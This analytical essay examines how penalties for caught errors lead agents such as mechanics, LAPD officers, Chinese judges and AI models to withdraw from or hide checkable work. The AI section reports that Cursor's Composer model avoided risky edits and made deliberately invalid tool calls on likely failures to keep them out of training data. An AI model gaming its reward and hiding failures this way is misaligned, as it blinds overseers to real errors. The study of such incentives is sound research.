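# How penalties for detected errors teach agents to avoid checkable work

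## What happens when an agent is scored on its detected mistakes

Many institutions judge work by counting the mistakes that somebody notices. A court system may count how often higher courts reverse a judge, a police department may count the complaints against an officer, and a software company may count how often users reject what its AI model writes. These counts are easy to collect, but they depend on both how often the person or machine makes mistakes and how often anybody notices, so they don't measure quality alone.

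A detected-error penalty is a loss of score, pay, standing or training reward that follows only when somebody catches a mistake. Detection probability is the chance that a mistake, once made, is caught and counted against the agent (the person or machine doing the work). Work is checkable when its mistakes have a high detection probability. For example, the arithmetic on an invoice is checkable, but the decision to buy the company that sent the invoice mostly isn't, or not for years.

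An agent penalized for detected mistakes, such as a mechanic whose garage docks pay for every car that comes back within a month, can improve its record in several ways.

- The mechanic may take more care, for instance by test-driving each car before handing it over. Care means fewer mistakes on the same work, and it is what the garage had in mind.
- Withdrawal means doing less of the penalised work. The mechanic turns away old cars with intermittent electrical faults.
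- Substitution means moving to work whose mistakes are less likely to surface. The mechanic volunteers for rust-proofing, where a botched job takes three winters to show.
- Concealment lowers the chance that a mistake gets onto the record and leaves the work as it was. The mechanic gives customers a private phone number and fixes returning cars after hours.
- Cover-seeking means collecting extra tests, paperwork or approvals as protection from blame. The mechanic orders a diagnostic scan that the car doesn't need and has the manager sign off on the repair.

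Of these, only care reliably gets customers better repairs. Withdrawal is sometimes right, since a mechanic who can't fix a hybrid gearbox should send it elsewhere, but it can also leave the car broken. That is an error of omission, or harm from failing to act. Penalties for detected errors mostly punish errors of commission, where the harm comes from acting wrongly, because a customer can't bring a car back for a bad repair if the garage never took it in.

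### AI systems under the same kind of score

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. The system tries actions and receives a number, the reward, that depends on how they turned out. Training then makes high-reward actions more likely by adjusting the system's policy, the rule that maps each situation to an action or to a set of probabilities over actions. If reward drops whenever a user or a program catches an error, training strengthens whatever behaviour gets caught less, even if the system does not fear penalties.

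*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trained its coding model Composer on the reactions of real users. The training produced a new version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made to users' code. Composer learned to withdraw from risky edits by asking clarifying questions instead, since it could not be penalized for code it never wrote. Cursor had also been discarding training examples that contained an invalid tool call, which is a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data. This comes close to concealment, because Composer still failed the tasks but its failures were not counted. Cursor started counting invalid calls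 as failures and changed the reward for edits.

Programmers can usually tell fairly soon whether code works, but much other work can't be checked so quickly. Scalable oversight studies methods for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot fully evaluate unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the relevant skills. A 2016 definition stresses the scarcity of human attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents both definitions and reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), one line of this research explores how less capable systems could oversee more capable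 ones. In all of these settings, the probability of detecting an error is low for some tasks and high for others, so an agent penalized for detected errors can improve its score by substituting hard-to-check work for checkable work.

### The payoff of a task

Let *w* be the reward for doing a task, *P* the penalty for a caught error, *e* the chance that the agent gets the task wrong and *d* the detection probability. On average the task is worth

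$$\text{payoff} = w - P \cdot e \cdot d$$

Care lowers *e* and concealment lowers *d*, and halving either is worth the same to the agent. Substitution swaps the task for one where the product of *e* and *d* is smaller. Withdrawal makes the whole payoff zero. Cover-seeking mostly lowers *P*, because a mechanic with a signed form takes less of the blame.

Suppose an agent can choose between two tasks that each pay 1, and each caught error costs 5.

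| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 10% | 30% |
| Chance that a reviewer catches an error | 90% | 10% |
| Recorded errors, as a share of tasks | 9% | 3% |
| Payoff at a penalty of 5 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Penalty at which the payoff reaches zero | about 11 | about 33 |

The agent picks B. True errors triple, from 10% to 30% of tasks, and undetected errors rise from 1% to 27%. The penalty still looks successful to the manager who introduced it, because recorded errors fall from 9% to 3%.

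A harsher penalty doesn't help. Every extra point of penalty costs the agent 0.09 on A and 0.03 on B, so B is ahead at any penalty above zero. Above about 11 task A is worth less than nothing and only B is worth doing. Above about 33 the agent does best to do nothing at all. The checkable work disappears first. (A theorem on reward shaping identifies additions to a reward that leave the best policy unchanged, and a charge for caught errors is generally not one of them.)

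For task A to match B's score of 0.85, the agent would have to cut its error rate on A from 10% to about 3.3%, even if the extra care took no time or effort. But care improves the score far more on A than on B. Cutting the error rate by five percentage points adds 0.225 to the score on A and 0.025 on B. So an agent with a fixed mix of both tasks will put its care into A, while an agent that can choose its tasks will avoid A altogether. In any real case, the agent's response depends heavily on how freely it can choose its work.

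The formula leaves out conscience. Suppose every true error lowers the agent's payoff by *m*, through regret or hurt professional pride, whether or not anybody catches it. Moving from A to B then reduces expected penalties by 0.06*P* but adds 0.2*m* in losses from extra errors, so the agent stays with A if *m* is more than 0.3*P*. At a penalty of 5, *m* must be more than 1.5, and doubling the penalty doubles that threshold. The formula also assumes that the agent knows *e* and *d*. People learn these slowly and often badly. A training process doesn't need to estimate either, because over many trials the reward already reflects both. An overseer who knew *d* for each task could divide the penalty by it, so that the expected penalty depended only on true errors, but *d* is usually unknown.

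### Holmström and Milgrom on jobs with several tasks

Economists analyzed the general version of this problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many workers receive a fixed wage when the standard theory recommended incentive pay. They argued that this happens because most jobs contain several tasks, some much easier to measure than others. One of their examples was the debate over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop fostering curiosity, creative thinking and writing so they could drill what the test covered.

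In the model, an employer sees a noisy measure *x* of performance and pays *αx* + *β*, a commission *α* on measured performance plus a fixed sum *β*. The worker divides attention between tasks. How burdensome the worker finds the job depends only on the total, so each hour goes to whichever task earns the most. The worker will therefore do both of two tasks only if an extra hour on each earns the same. An extra hour on a task that nobody can measure earns nothing, so an employer who wants both done must also pay nothing for an extra hour on the measurable one.

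Their proof uses a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and without any of these the job is worthless to the homeowner. If the homeowner pays a bonus for punctuality, the contractor attends only to punctuality, so the job has no value. If the homeowner instead penalizes punctuality, the contractor ignores it. The proof assumes the contractor doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours, so under a fixed wage the contractor has no reason to prefer one split of those hours to another and will split them as the homeowner asks. The fixed wage is therefore best, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

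The case in this paper that applies to detected-error penalties is the negative commission, where the worker abandons the measured activity. This is the reverse of the lesson people usually take from the paper, that workers do what their employer measures. Task A carries a negative commission once the penalty passes 11. Below 11, the agent still switches to task B, because attention goes where it earns most and B nets 0.85 while A nets 0.55.

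The result assumes that pay is linear in measured performance, that attention moves freely between tasks, that the employer cannot do without the unmeasured task, and that the worker is willing to do some work unpaid. The free movement of attention matters most here. If time spent on one task makes the other easier, a commission on the measurable task can raise both, and Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best commission is then higher. For example, a teacher's grammar drills might make essays easier to teach. As evidence, they cite fast food, where franchisees keep at least 90% of sales while managers of nearly identical company-owned stores typically get no explicit incentive pay, and electronics firms, which tended to employ their own sales staff where individual sales were hard to measure. These patterns fit the model but could have other explanations. The model also suggests remedies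 other than pay. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, or can restrict the competing activity. In the example above, that would mean assigning task A instead of offering a choice.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI systems. They prove that if an evaluation covers only some dimensions of quality, and training responds to the evaluation at all, the system will put too little effort into the dimensions left out. They present this as a structural fact that holds whatever the alignment method, and within the model it does. However, the theorem gives only the direction of the distortion, and its size depends on how strongly the evaluation drives behaviour. The model also assumes a fixed task, where covering a dimension always draws effort towards it. It therefore accounts for the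 neglect of unmeasured quality, but not for an agent switching from covered work to other tasks.

### When to answer and when to abstain

For a machine that answers questions, withdrawal takes the form of abstention: it replies "I don't know" or gives no answer. Here there is an exact rule. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero exactly when

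$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With no penalty, the machine should always guess. With a penalty of λ = 1, it should answer only when it is more likely right than wrong. The threshold rises to 80% confidence at λ = 4 and 90% at λ = 9.

The rule goes back to Chow (1970), who derived it for pattern recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, give the general form, which is to abstain when the expected loss from the best available answer exceeds the penalty for abstaining. They also prove that a threshold of the same kind is optimal if the designer instead fixes a maximum error rate or a minimum share of cases the machine must answer.

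Current tests of language models use the rule with various penalties. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so λ is 1. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which examines systems that look up documents before answering, sets λ at 4. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives the penalty, *t*/(1 − *t*), from a desired confidence *t*, and recommends stating *t* in the question. Cursor used the rule in a product that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified version in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0, so a suggestion is worth showing if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. If these are relative changes, users accepted about as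 many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model withdrew in a useful way, mostly by dropping suggestions that users would have rejected.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule stops being optimal once the estimates of *p* contain errors. The rule also depends on every wrong answer scoring −λ. If a checker instead catches wrong answers with probability *d*, and an uncaught one earns 1 like a right answer, then answering is worth 1 − (1 + λ)(1 − *p*)*d*. This is the earlier payoff formula with *P* equal to 1 + λ, so the penalty of 5 in the example corresponds to a λ of 4. At that setting, a machine should accept up to a 20% chance of error if the checker catches every wrong answer, and up to 40% if it catches half. If the checker catches a fifth or less, answering never has a negative payoff, however likely the answer is to be wrong, so the penalty no longer gives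 the machine a reason to be cautious on questions where errors are so rarely caught.

### Telling the responses apart

A fall in recorded errors could result from any of the five responses. For any one type of work, the number of recorded errors is the number of tasks times *e* times *d*, so a drop in any of the three lowers it. An observer who has only the record cannot tell which one changed. The observer most needs a measure of true errors that does not depend on detection. With that measure and a count of the tasks done, the observer can calculate *d* by division.

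| Response | True error rate on the same work | Amount and mix of work | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Falls | Steady | More time per task |
| Withdrawal | Little change | Falls, most among hard cases | More harm from omission |
| Substitution | Little change within each type, but can rise overall | Shifts to less checkable types | Recorded errors fall mainly because the mix changes |
| Concealment | Little change | Steady | A smaller share of true errors reaches the record |
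| Cover-seeking | Little change | Steady | More tests, signatures and referrals |

Real agents mix these, and withdrawal is easy to mistake for care. If a surgeon stops operating on the sickest patients, the average result improves even though no operation has gone better. To tell the two apart, evaluators have to compare cases of equal difficulty from before and after the penalty was introduced, preferably also against a group that never faced it. They can count true errors by having experts re-examine a random sample of cases, whether or not anybody complained, by planting cases with known answers, or by using outcomes that emerge later regardless of what the agent wrote down.

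Machine learning offers unusually clean measurements because researchers can give every version of a model the same questions and hold the answer key. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a small language model on competition mathematics, scoring it 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. As λ went from 0 to 10, wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75%. Abstentions rose from almost none to 34%, and right answers fell from nearly 89% to about 63%, so most of what the model gave up was work it used to get right. Someone who saw only the wrong answers would miss this loss and conclude that the model had become four times as careful. The tradeoff was much better with λ at 1, where wrong answers fell to 6.25% and right answers only to 87.6%. The model could not gain by switching to work where its errors would go undetected, since the key caught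 every error. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) adds that option by letting a model choose between an answer that a program verifies and a verdict that nobody checks.

Mohamadi and colleagues also found that a penalty may not change behaviour at all. They told eleven leading models of 2025 that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer, but the models still typically abstained on less than 1% of questions. The penalty changed behaviour when it was part of training, but hardly at all when it was only stated in the instructions.

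Cursor detected Composer's withdrawal from work by monitoring how often the model edited code, a rate that was dropping steeply. The reward alone could not have shown this, because asking questions instead of editing protected the reward.

Much of the work that scalable oversight concerns has neither an answer key nor a simple count of edits. Researchers instead use sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model with the help of an oversight technique, and experts who take no part in that supervision provide the standard of comparison. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the measure as the gap between results under non-expert and expert supervision. In the first experiment of *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, people who simply questioned a model in conversation produced good but imperfect answers on two hard question-answering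 tasks. Comparison with experts can reveal errors whether or not the non-experts detected them, but only on tasks that some expert can still judge.

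## Los Angeles police and the investigation of every complaint, 1998 to 2006

Patrol officers work mostly out of their supervisors' sight, so a police department learns of many mistakes only when a member of the public complains. The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) made complaints much more dangerous to its officers' careers in 1998, then much less dangerous at the end of 2002. In *Drive and Wave*, the economist Canice Prendergast (2021) uses these changes to study how the penalty for a complaint affects what officers do.

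### The rule and its reversal

The 1998 rule followed a scandal over an anti-gang squad at the Rampart station. One officer had robbed a bank, and another had stolen three kilograms of cocaine from the evidence room. Courts overturned more than 100 convictions. Under the rule, every complaint from the public went to the Internal Affairs Division, which opened a formal investigation or, in less serious cases, sent the complaint back to the station commander for discipline. Recorded complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 6,965 in 1998 and 9,244 in 2000. The department removed an average of 13 officers a year for misconduct between 1992 and 1997, and 60 in 1998.

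A complaint hurt an officer even if it was false, because the department would not promote or transfer anyone with an open case, and the average investigation in 1999 took 8.8 months. Many officers believed that gang members coordinated their complaints to block the careers of effective police. In a 1999 survey, 80% of officers said they feared punishment for an honest mistake. Being careful could not fully protect an officer, because even a blameless arrest might lead to a complaint. Officers could avoid that risk by staying in the car.

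The system broke down as complaints backed up. In November 2002 an independent monitor overseeing a reform agreement between the city and the US Department of Justice warned that complaints were clogging the department. Five days later the LAPD announced that commanders could classify a complaint as "non-disciplinary" and close it without punishment. The exemption was narrow on paper, since it excluded allegations of unauthorized force, discrimination, unlawful search and dishonesty. But the number of complaints the department upheld, including serious ones, fell from 3,256 in the first half of 2002 to 916 in the first half of 2006, while people still filed more than 5,000 a year. In the final quarters of 2006, 2007 and 2008, the department upheld 8 of 821 complaints of unauthorized force and none of 213 complaints of discrimination or racial profiling.

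### Drive and wave

Officers described their policing under the 1998 rule as "drive and wave", meaning that they cruised down a street in a patrol car without stopping to deal with anybody. Many officers told the panel reviewing the scandal that they now acted only on radio calls, because a call gave them a reason to approach someone.

Prendergast measures the withdrawal by dividing arrests by reported crimes. This rate barely changed in 1999 and then dropped steeply. The delay makes sense if officers first had to see what long investigations did to their colleagues' careers. The average rate for 1999 to 2002 was lower than in 1997 and 1998 at 17 of the department's 18 stations, and it rose at all but one after the reversal.

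| Measure | 1998 to 2002 | 2002 to 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| LAPD arrests per crime, all crimes | Down 40% | Back to the 1998 level |
| LAPD arrests per crime, serious crimes | Down 29% | About half the loss recovered |
| LAPD narcotics arrests | Down 44% by 2001 | Full recovery |
| LAPD homicides | Up 49% | Down 35% |
| Sheriff's Department arrests per crime, all crimes | Within 4% | Within 4% |
| Sheriff's Department homicides | No change | Up 5% on average |

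The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department is a good comparison because it polices a similar population nearby and did not change its oversight. Nine of its stations, which handle almost half of its crime, sit among areas that the LAPD patrols, and the arrest rate hardly moved at those stations either. Arrests that the FBI and the California Highway Patrol made inside the city show no matching dip and recovery. LAPD arrests per telephone call and per dispatched unit also fell and recovered, so the pattern does not simply reflect a change in which incidents officers wrote up as crimes.

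The recovery is less clear for serious crimes. The arrest rate for these crimes kept falling at half of the LAPD's stations after 2002, but it also fell at nearly nine in ten sheriff's stations, so the LAPD still improved relative to the sheriff's department.

Police use of force and street stops moved in the same direction as arrests, but consistent records begin only in 2001 and 2002, so they cover only the reversal. Force per serious crime rose about 35%. Stops rose 49%, from 587,000 in 2002 to an average of 875,000 a year from 2004 to 2006, though Prendergast gives the increase as 60% in one place and 70% in another.

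A scandal can lower arrests without any change in the rules, for instance by making residents less willing to help the police. Prendergast's best answer to this objection is the 2002 reversal, which an administrative backlog caused and the department didn't publicize. The reversal also provided a test of his earlier explanation. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector* (Prendergast, 2001) had attributed reduced crime-fighting to fear of investigation before arrests recovered as that fear eased.

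However, the new complaint process arrived under a new chief, William Bratton, and Prendergast does not include this among his alternative explanations. If Bratton wanted more stops and arrests, he might have got them whatever happened to complaints. The comparison with the sheriff can't rule this out, because the sheriff's officers didn't work for Bratton. This weakens the evidence from the recovery but not the evidence from the earlier fall.

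Prendergast is more cautious about crime. Homicide arrests fell from 1.08 per killing to 0.67, a drop that potential killers might notice, whereas the chance of an arrest for burglary fell only from 17% to 12%. Killings rose as arrests fell, then declined again. But before 1998, homicides had been falling faster in the LAPD's area than in the sheriff's, so it is hard to say what would have happened without the reform, and Prendergast draws no conclusion about crime in general. The rise in killings could also have caused the drop in the arrest rate, because detectives facing a surge may solve a smaller share of cases. And "drive and wave" describes patrol officers, while homicide arrests depend heavily on detectives.

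### Who can complain about what

In Prendergast's model, stricter oversight can reduce policing. After a crime, an officer can choose not to get involved, deal with the suspect lawfully, or deal with the suspect using excessive force, defined here as anything beyond the officer's legal powers. Dealing with the suspect takes effort *c* and raises the chance of an arrest by *a*. Excessive force raises it by a further *f*. An arrest is worth *r* to the officer, through pride or promotion.

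Suspects can complain about force, and victims can complain that the officer did nothing. Let *s* be the chance that apparent force leads to the penalty *P* through a suspect's complaint, and *v* the chance that inaction does so through a victim's. Both chances depend on how credible the complaints are and how often the department investigates them. Encounters do not always turn out as the officer intends, however. With probability φ, which is at least one half, the outcome matches the officer's intention. Otherwise a lawful encounter gets out of hand, or an investigator mistakes it for force, and an officer who meant to use force may likewise end up not using it. Leaving out what all three choices have in common, they pay

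$$\begin{aligned}
\text{stay out:}&\quad -vP\\
\text{lawful:}&\quad ar-c-(1-\varphi)sP\\
\text{force:}&\quad (a+f)r-c-\varphi sP
\end{aligned}$$

Comparing the lawful option with each of the others gives the range of *s* in which the officer polices lawfully:

$$\frac{fr}{(2\varphi-1)P} < s < \frac{ar-c+vP}{(1-\varphi)P}$$

When suspect oversight is below the range, officers gain from using force because the extra arrests outweigh the expected penalty. When it is above the range, even lawful encounters are too risky for them. The upper limit rises with *v*, so a department can listen more to suspects without its officers reducing their effort if it also listens more to victims. When *v* is too low, the range can vanish, and then no level of suspect oversight produces lawful policing.

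As an invented example, suppose an arrest is worth 10, the penalty is worth −20, and dealing with the suspect is itself worth −1. Dealing with the suspect raises the chance of an arrest by 20 percentage points, force raises it by another 10 points, and φ is 0.8.

| *s* (suspects) | *v* (victims) | Stay out | Lawful | Force | The officer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | Force |
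| 15% | 0% | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | Lawful |
| 40% | 0% | 0 | −0.6 | −4.4 | Stay out |
| 40% | 5% | −1 | −0.6 | −4.4 | Lawful |

When *s* rises from 5% to 15%, the abuse ends, but at 40% the officer stops policing altogether. He resumes if a victim's complaint has a 5% chance of succeeding. The argument depends heavily on φ being below 1. If lawful encounters never led to a penalty, no amount of suspect oversight would make a lawful officer stop policing, which is why the survey answers about honest mistakes matter.

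Prendergast reads the 1998 rule as a large increase in *s* with hardly any change in *v*, and treats it as a case of Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask problem. A lack of complaints from suspects may only mean that officers are leaving them alone, whereas a retailer can take a lack of complaints as good news because a customer whose parcel never came will usually complain.

The evidence that victims had little influence is fairly good, though it comes from after the reversal. In the first quarter of 2005, the LAPD upheld 71 complaints of neglect of duty, of which only 9 concerned a failure to investigate properly. Others involved procedural lapses such as miscounting money. Victims also have trouble recognizing neglect, because even serious crimes typically lead to an arrest only about 20% of the time. Chicago has a similar problem. *Going the Extra Mile* (2025), a study of complaints against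 the police there, finds that the difficulty of filing a complaint deters people from reporting misconduct, especially potential crime victims who had sought help.

Narcotics and prostitution offences usually have no victim to phone the police or to object when an officer drives past, so *v* is close to zero for these crimes. If victims' complaints had kept officers working on burglaries and assaults, narcotics arrests should have fallen much further than other arrests. In Prendergast's comparison, narcotics arrests fell by 40% between 1998 and 2002 and other arrests by 34%, and the station-level estimate of the difference is not statistically significant. Prendergast concludes that victims' complaints did little to restrain officers anywhere. That may be right, but the model would also have fitted a large gap, so the small gap is only weak support for the model.

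### Which arrests disappeared

Fewer arrests might be an improvement. In the model, an officer who stops using force also makes fewer arrests, and Prendergast accepts that this drop in arrests can leave the public better off. Arrests for violent crime fell about as much as the others, so officers were not dropping only trivial cases. But the study doesn't track what happened to arrests in court, so it can't show how many of the missing ones would have held up there.

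If officers had mainly become more careful under the strict rule, they should have used less force per arrest. The published figures allow a rough check, based on what changed after the strict period. From 2002 to 2006, force per serious crime rose by a little over a third, while arrests per crime rose by about two thirds, from 60% of their 1998 level back to 100%. So force per arrest was, if anything, higher at the end of the strict period than in 2006, as one would expect if officers had withdrawn from police work, but not if they had mainly become more careful. The check is rough because the two ratios use different crime counts, and because force jumped in 2003, before arrests had fully recovered.

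The evidence for substitution is weaker. Officers who answered radio calls but ignored what they saw on patrol were choosing safer work, but nobody has measured how much time they shifted from patrol to calls. Arrest rates fell for all seven serious crimes that Prendergast tracks, and narcotics arrests fell similarly, which doesn't suggest much of a shift between types of crime. There is also a hint of cover-seeking in the reported assaults on officers, which rose from about 560 a year to 840 a year in 2000 to 2002, even as arrests fell, and then dropped to 621. Officers may have reported assaults early in case the suspect complained, or suspects may have grown bolder.

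A study of Chicago tests more directly which arrests officers stop making under oversight. In 2014 an Illinois court ruled that records of police misconduct were public, and that August the police union's president wrote to members about the decision. Ba, Rim and Rivera (2024), in *The Relationship between Officer Misconduct and Conviction-less Arrests*, used court records to identify arrests that led to no charges or a not-guilty verdict. Officers made fewer of these arrests after the ruling, so they seem to have been taking more care. The effect was strongest among officers with no recent complaints and weakest among those with three or more in the previous year. After the union letter, there were signs that the officers with three or more complaints were withdrawing from policing. Their arrests were also the most likely to end without a conviction, so their withdrawal may have harmed the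 public less than a count of arrests would suggest.

### Other cities

Chicago also provides the main evidence that oversight need not cause withdrawal. Ba and Rivera's *The Effect of Police Oversight on Crime and Allegations of Misconduct* (2019) found that after union memos prompted officers there to monitor themselves more closely, serious complaints fell, with no change in crime or officers' effort. A later version, in Rivera's *Essays on the Economics of Policing and Crime* (2023), links the increased oversight to two unexpected court rulings that drew almost no public reaction. After a major scandal, by contrast, stops and use of force declined and crime rose. Ba and Rivera argue that research based on scandals mixes up the effect of oversight with the effect of public anger.

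Devi and Fryer (2020) found a similar divide among federal investigations of police departments. According to *What Does Federal Oversight Do to Policing and Public Safety?* (Campbell, 2025), they found that investigations following a viral incident reduced policing and increased crime, while the others reduced crime without changing the amount of policing.

Public anger can't be the whole explanation. The 2002 reversal in Los Angeles happened quietly, and in Campbell's own study, Seattle officers pulled back during a 2011 federal investigation that drew little public outrage. Stops that officers made on their own initiative fell by 24%. Traffic and suspicious-activity stops had been 55% of the total but accounted for 94% of the fall, while checks on premises held steady. Arrest reports became 26% longer, probably because officers wanted the cover of a fuller record in case anyone questioned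 them.

Serious crime in Seattle did not detectably rise. Campbell's comparison with other cities rules out increases of more than about 2.5% in car theft and violent crime, but homicides, which are too rare to measure well, could have risen by as much as 37%. Cho, Gonçalves and Weisburst (2021) also found no increase in crime when arrests dropped briefly after an officer's death. Arrests for minor offences fell the most. Both studies suggest that officers can safely give up a good deal of low-value work. In Los Angeles, however, arrests for serious and violent crimes also fell steeply, and stayed low for about three years.

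Differences in the penalty probably explain some of the disagreement. In Los Angeles, a single unproven complaint could delay a promotion for most of a year, so officers had reason to avoid any contact that might lead to a complaint. Rozema and Schanzenbach (2023) studied Chicago officers after investigators had upheld an allegation against them, and found that the officers' misconduct fell, with no sign of disengagement. Mikdash (2023) found that internal investigations changed neither officers' effort nor their use of force, even when the investigations ended in a suspension.

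The same investigators can have opposite effects on arrests at different times. Jordan and Kim's *Strengthening police oversight* (2025) examines Chicago, where complaints went more or less at random to supervisors who differed in how often they obtained the sworn statements needed to open an investigation. Officers whose complaints went to a stricter supervisor received fewer new complaints over the next three months. Before a major scandal, these officers also made more arrests, which is hard to reconcile with withdrawal from police work, but after it they made fewer.

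Officers' accounts of withdrawal call for some caution. In the 2003 Los Angeles survey, more than 90% agreed that the threat of complaints kept police from being proactive. In *Why Police Pull Back?*, Béliveau, Mulone and Pérusse-Roy (2026) interviewed 59 officers in Quebec, all of whom had faced at least one complaint. Nearly all believed that police were pulling back, but only 16.3% described a near-total withdrawal of their own, and 36.7% reported no real change. The officers who withdrew most tended to blame investigations that their employer had started and that they considered unjust, more than complaints from outside. The researchers also reviewed earlier studies and concluded that broad, lasting declines in police activity are rare. The Los Angeles police therefore seem to have responded unusually strongly to an unusually harsh rule, and the arrest counts are better evidence of that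 response than the surveys.

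## Chinese judges scored on how often they were reversed

Most court systems detect a judge's mistake when the losing side appeals and a higher court changes the result. From 2011 to 2014, China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court (SPC), scored courts and judges partly on how often this happened. Judges could improve that part of their score by deciding cases better, or by resolving more cases through the court's own mediation instead of a judgment, because the parties can't appeal a settlement reached that way.

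### The Case Quality Assessment System

The Supreme People's Court (SPC) sits above some 3,000 courts, which then had about 120,000 judges. Most cases start in a basic-level court. The loser can appeal to an intermediate court, whose decision is final unless someone later shows an error that justifies reopening the case. Local governments funded the local courts and influenced who led them, so the SPC did not fully trust local leaders to supervise their judges and wanted numbers it could compare. It began testing a set of indices in 2008 and formally adopted the Case Quality Assessment System in 2011.

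The system had 31 indices in three groups. According to *An Uphill Battle* (2016), an article on how the scoring shaped civil justice, fairness made up 40% of the overall score, and efficiency and effectiveness 30% each. Within the fairness group, the rate at which higher courts reversed first-instance judgments or sent them back for retrial had a weight of 19%, and the rate at which courts corrected judgments already in force had a weight of 21%. Together these two rates made up 16% of the overall score.

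Fairness in this sense mostly meant agreement with the higher courts, and no index recorded whether litigants thought the court had treated them fairly. One index covered the quality of written judgments, but many courts put little effort into it. A draft marking scheme in Shaanxi province took off points for a judgment with more than six typing errors.

Judges' scores added up to a score for their division, and the divisions' scores added up to a score for the court. Court leaders used the scores to set year-end bonuses, which in some cases matched a judge's base salary. A judge who did badly on an important index could lose the bonus, be fined, or be transferred or demoted. The Supreme People's Court compared each court with the national best, worst and average, and some provincial courts published rankings. Because there was no pass mark, a court could reduce its reversals and still fall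 in the rankings.

### Settlements that nobody can appeal

In court mediation, a judge helps the parties reach a settlement that closes the case. *An Uphill Battle* argues that the heavy weight on reversals in judges' scores led them to favour mediation, because the parties can't appeal a mediated settlement and prosecutors, who can challenge civil judgments, rarely challenge a settlement. The judge still handles the same case but closes it in a way that is less likely to be reviewed, much as a language model might choose to give a verdict that nobody checks.

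Mediation did not make judges completely safe. A party could still apply to reopen a mediated case, and such applications lowered the court's score. People outside the case could also object, and they may have the best reason to, since both sides have agreed to the settlement. In Hebei province, Judge Ma Ruizhi mediated a loan dispute in which the litigants had withheld evidence to cheat a third party. The third party petitioned the higher courts, and in 2013 prosecutors charged Ma with abuse of power. Ma was suspended but eventually exonerated.

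A settlement can be as good as a judgment, and many litigants prefer one, but a judge who wants to avoid an appeal may push people into a bad deal. China Justice Observer's *Performance Appraisal* (2019) reports that some judges were keen to get parties to settle or withdraw, and in rare cases used coercion and inducement. If a plaintiff gives in to that pressure, the reversal rate doesn't reflect it.

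Some judges also put off deciding cases when they knew the parties would appeal any ruling. They found reasons to suspend the six-month time limit for closing a case. The new system made this kind of withdrawal harder by counting almost every late case against the judge, whatever the reason for the delay.

### Asking the appeal court first

Chinese judges can also avoid reversal by asking a higher court how to decide a pending case. This practice, called *qingshi* or "requesting instructions", is older than the 2011 scheme, and so are penalties for being reversed. In 1998 the SPC barred courts from punishing judges for simple legal error, but many local courts continued to fine judges, or to put a negative note in their career files, when a higher court interpreted the law differently. Judges at those courts had good reason to find out the higher court's interpretation before ruling.

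Asking a higher court for instructions to avoid blame does more damage than ordering an unnecessary medical test or getting an extra signature, because it weakens the appeal. The judge who hears the appeal may have given the advice, and is then unlikely to find it mistaken. A request for instructions therefore makes errors less likely to be detected, as well as reducing the blame for them. The practice also left higher courts with a large number of requests to answer, and the SPC included reforming it in its plans for 2004–2008 and 2009–2013.

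Judges had other reasons to ask for instructions. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body, described one in *Use of Advisory Opinions By the Judiciary Draws Media Fire* (2005). When a powerful government agency demanded a favourable ruling, a judge who gave in risked discipline from the higher court, and one who resisted risked angering officials. Asking for instructions passed the decision to somebody else. The number of requests therefore can't be used to measure how much judges feared reversal.

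In a more recent case, consulting higher courts probably helped a judge avoid being penalized for a reversal. An intermediate court reversed Judge Fu's ruling on who should pay a penalty fee of 2 million yuan, and Fu's own court then reviewed whether the judge was at fault. Fu replied that the high court had approved the ruling in advance and that the intermediate court had also been consulted. The reviewers decided that the reversal reflected only a difference in interpretation between the two courts, and they recorded no error.

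### Court J

The best inside view of the scheme comes from the 2012 newsletters of Court J, a pseudonym for a basic-level court in one of the richest cities on China's coast. The court's trial management office, which monitored the judges' work, sent them a newsletter at least once a week.

From October 2010 through December 2011, the intermediate court reversed 73 of Court J's decisions and sent 29 back for retrial. All but five were civil cases. The newsletter gave the rate as 0.65%, which implies about 15,700 cases, but Court J still ranked last among the basic-level courts in its city. Because every other basic-level court in the city had a lower rate, a few dozen cases could decide a court's rank. One basic-level court in Shenzhen had to keep its rate to 12% or less, although that figure may refer only to appealed cases.

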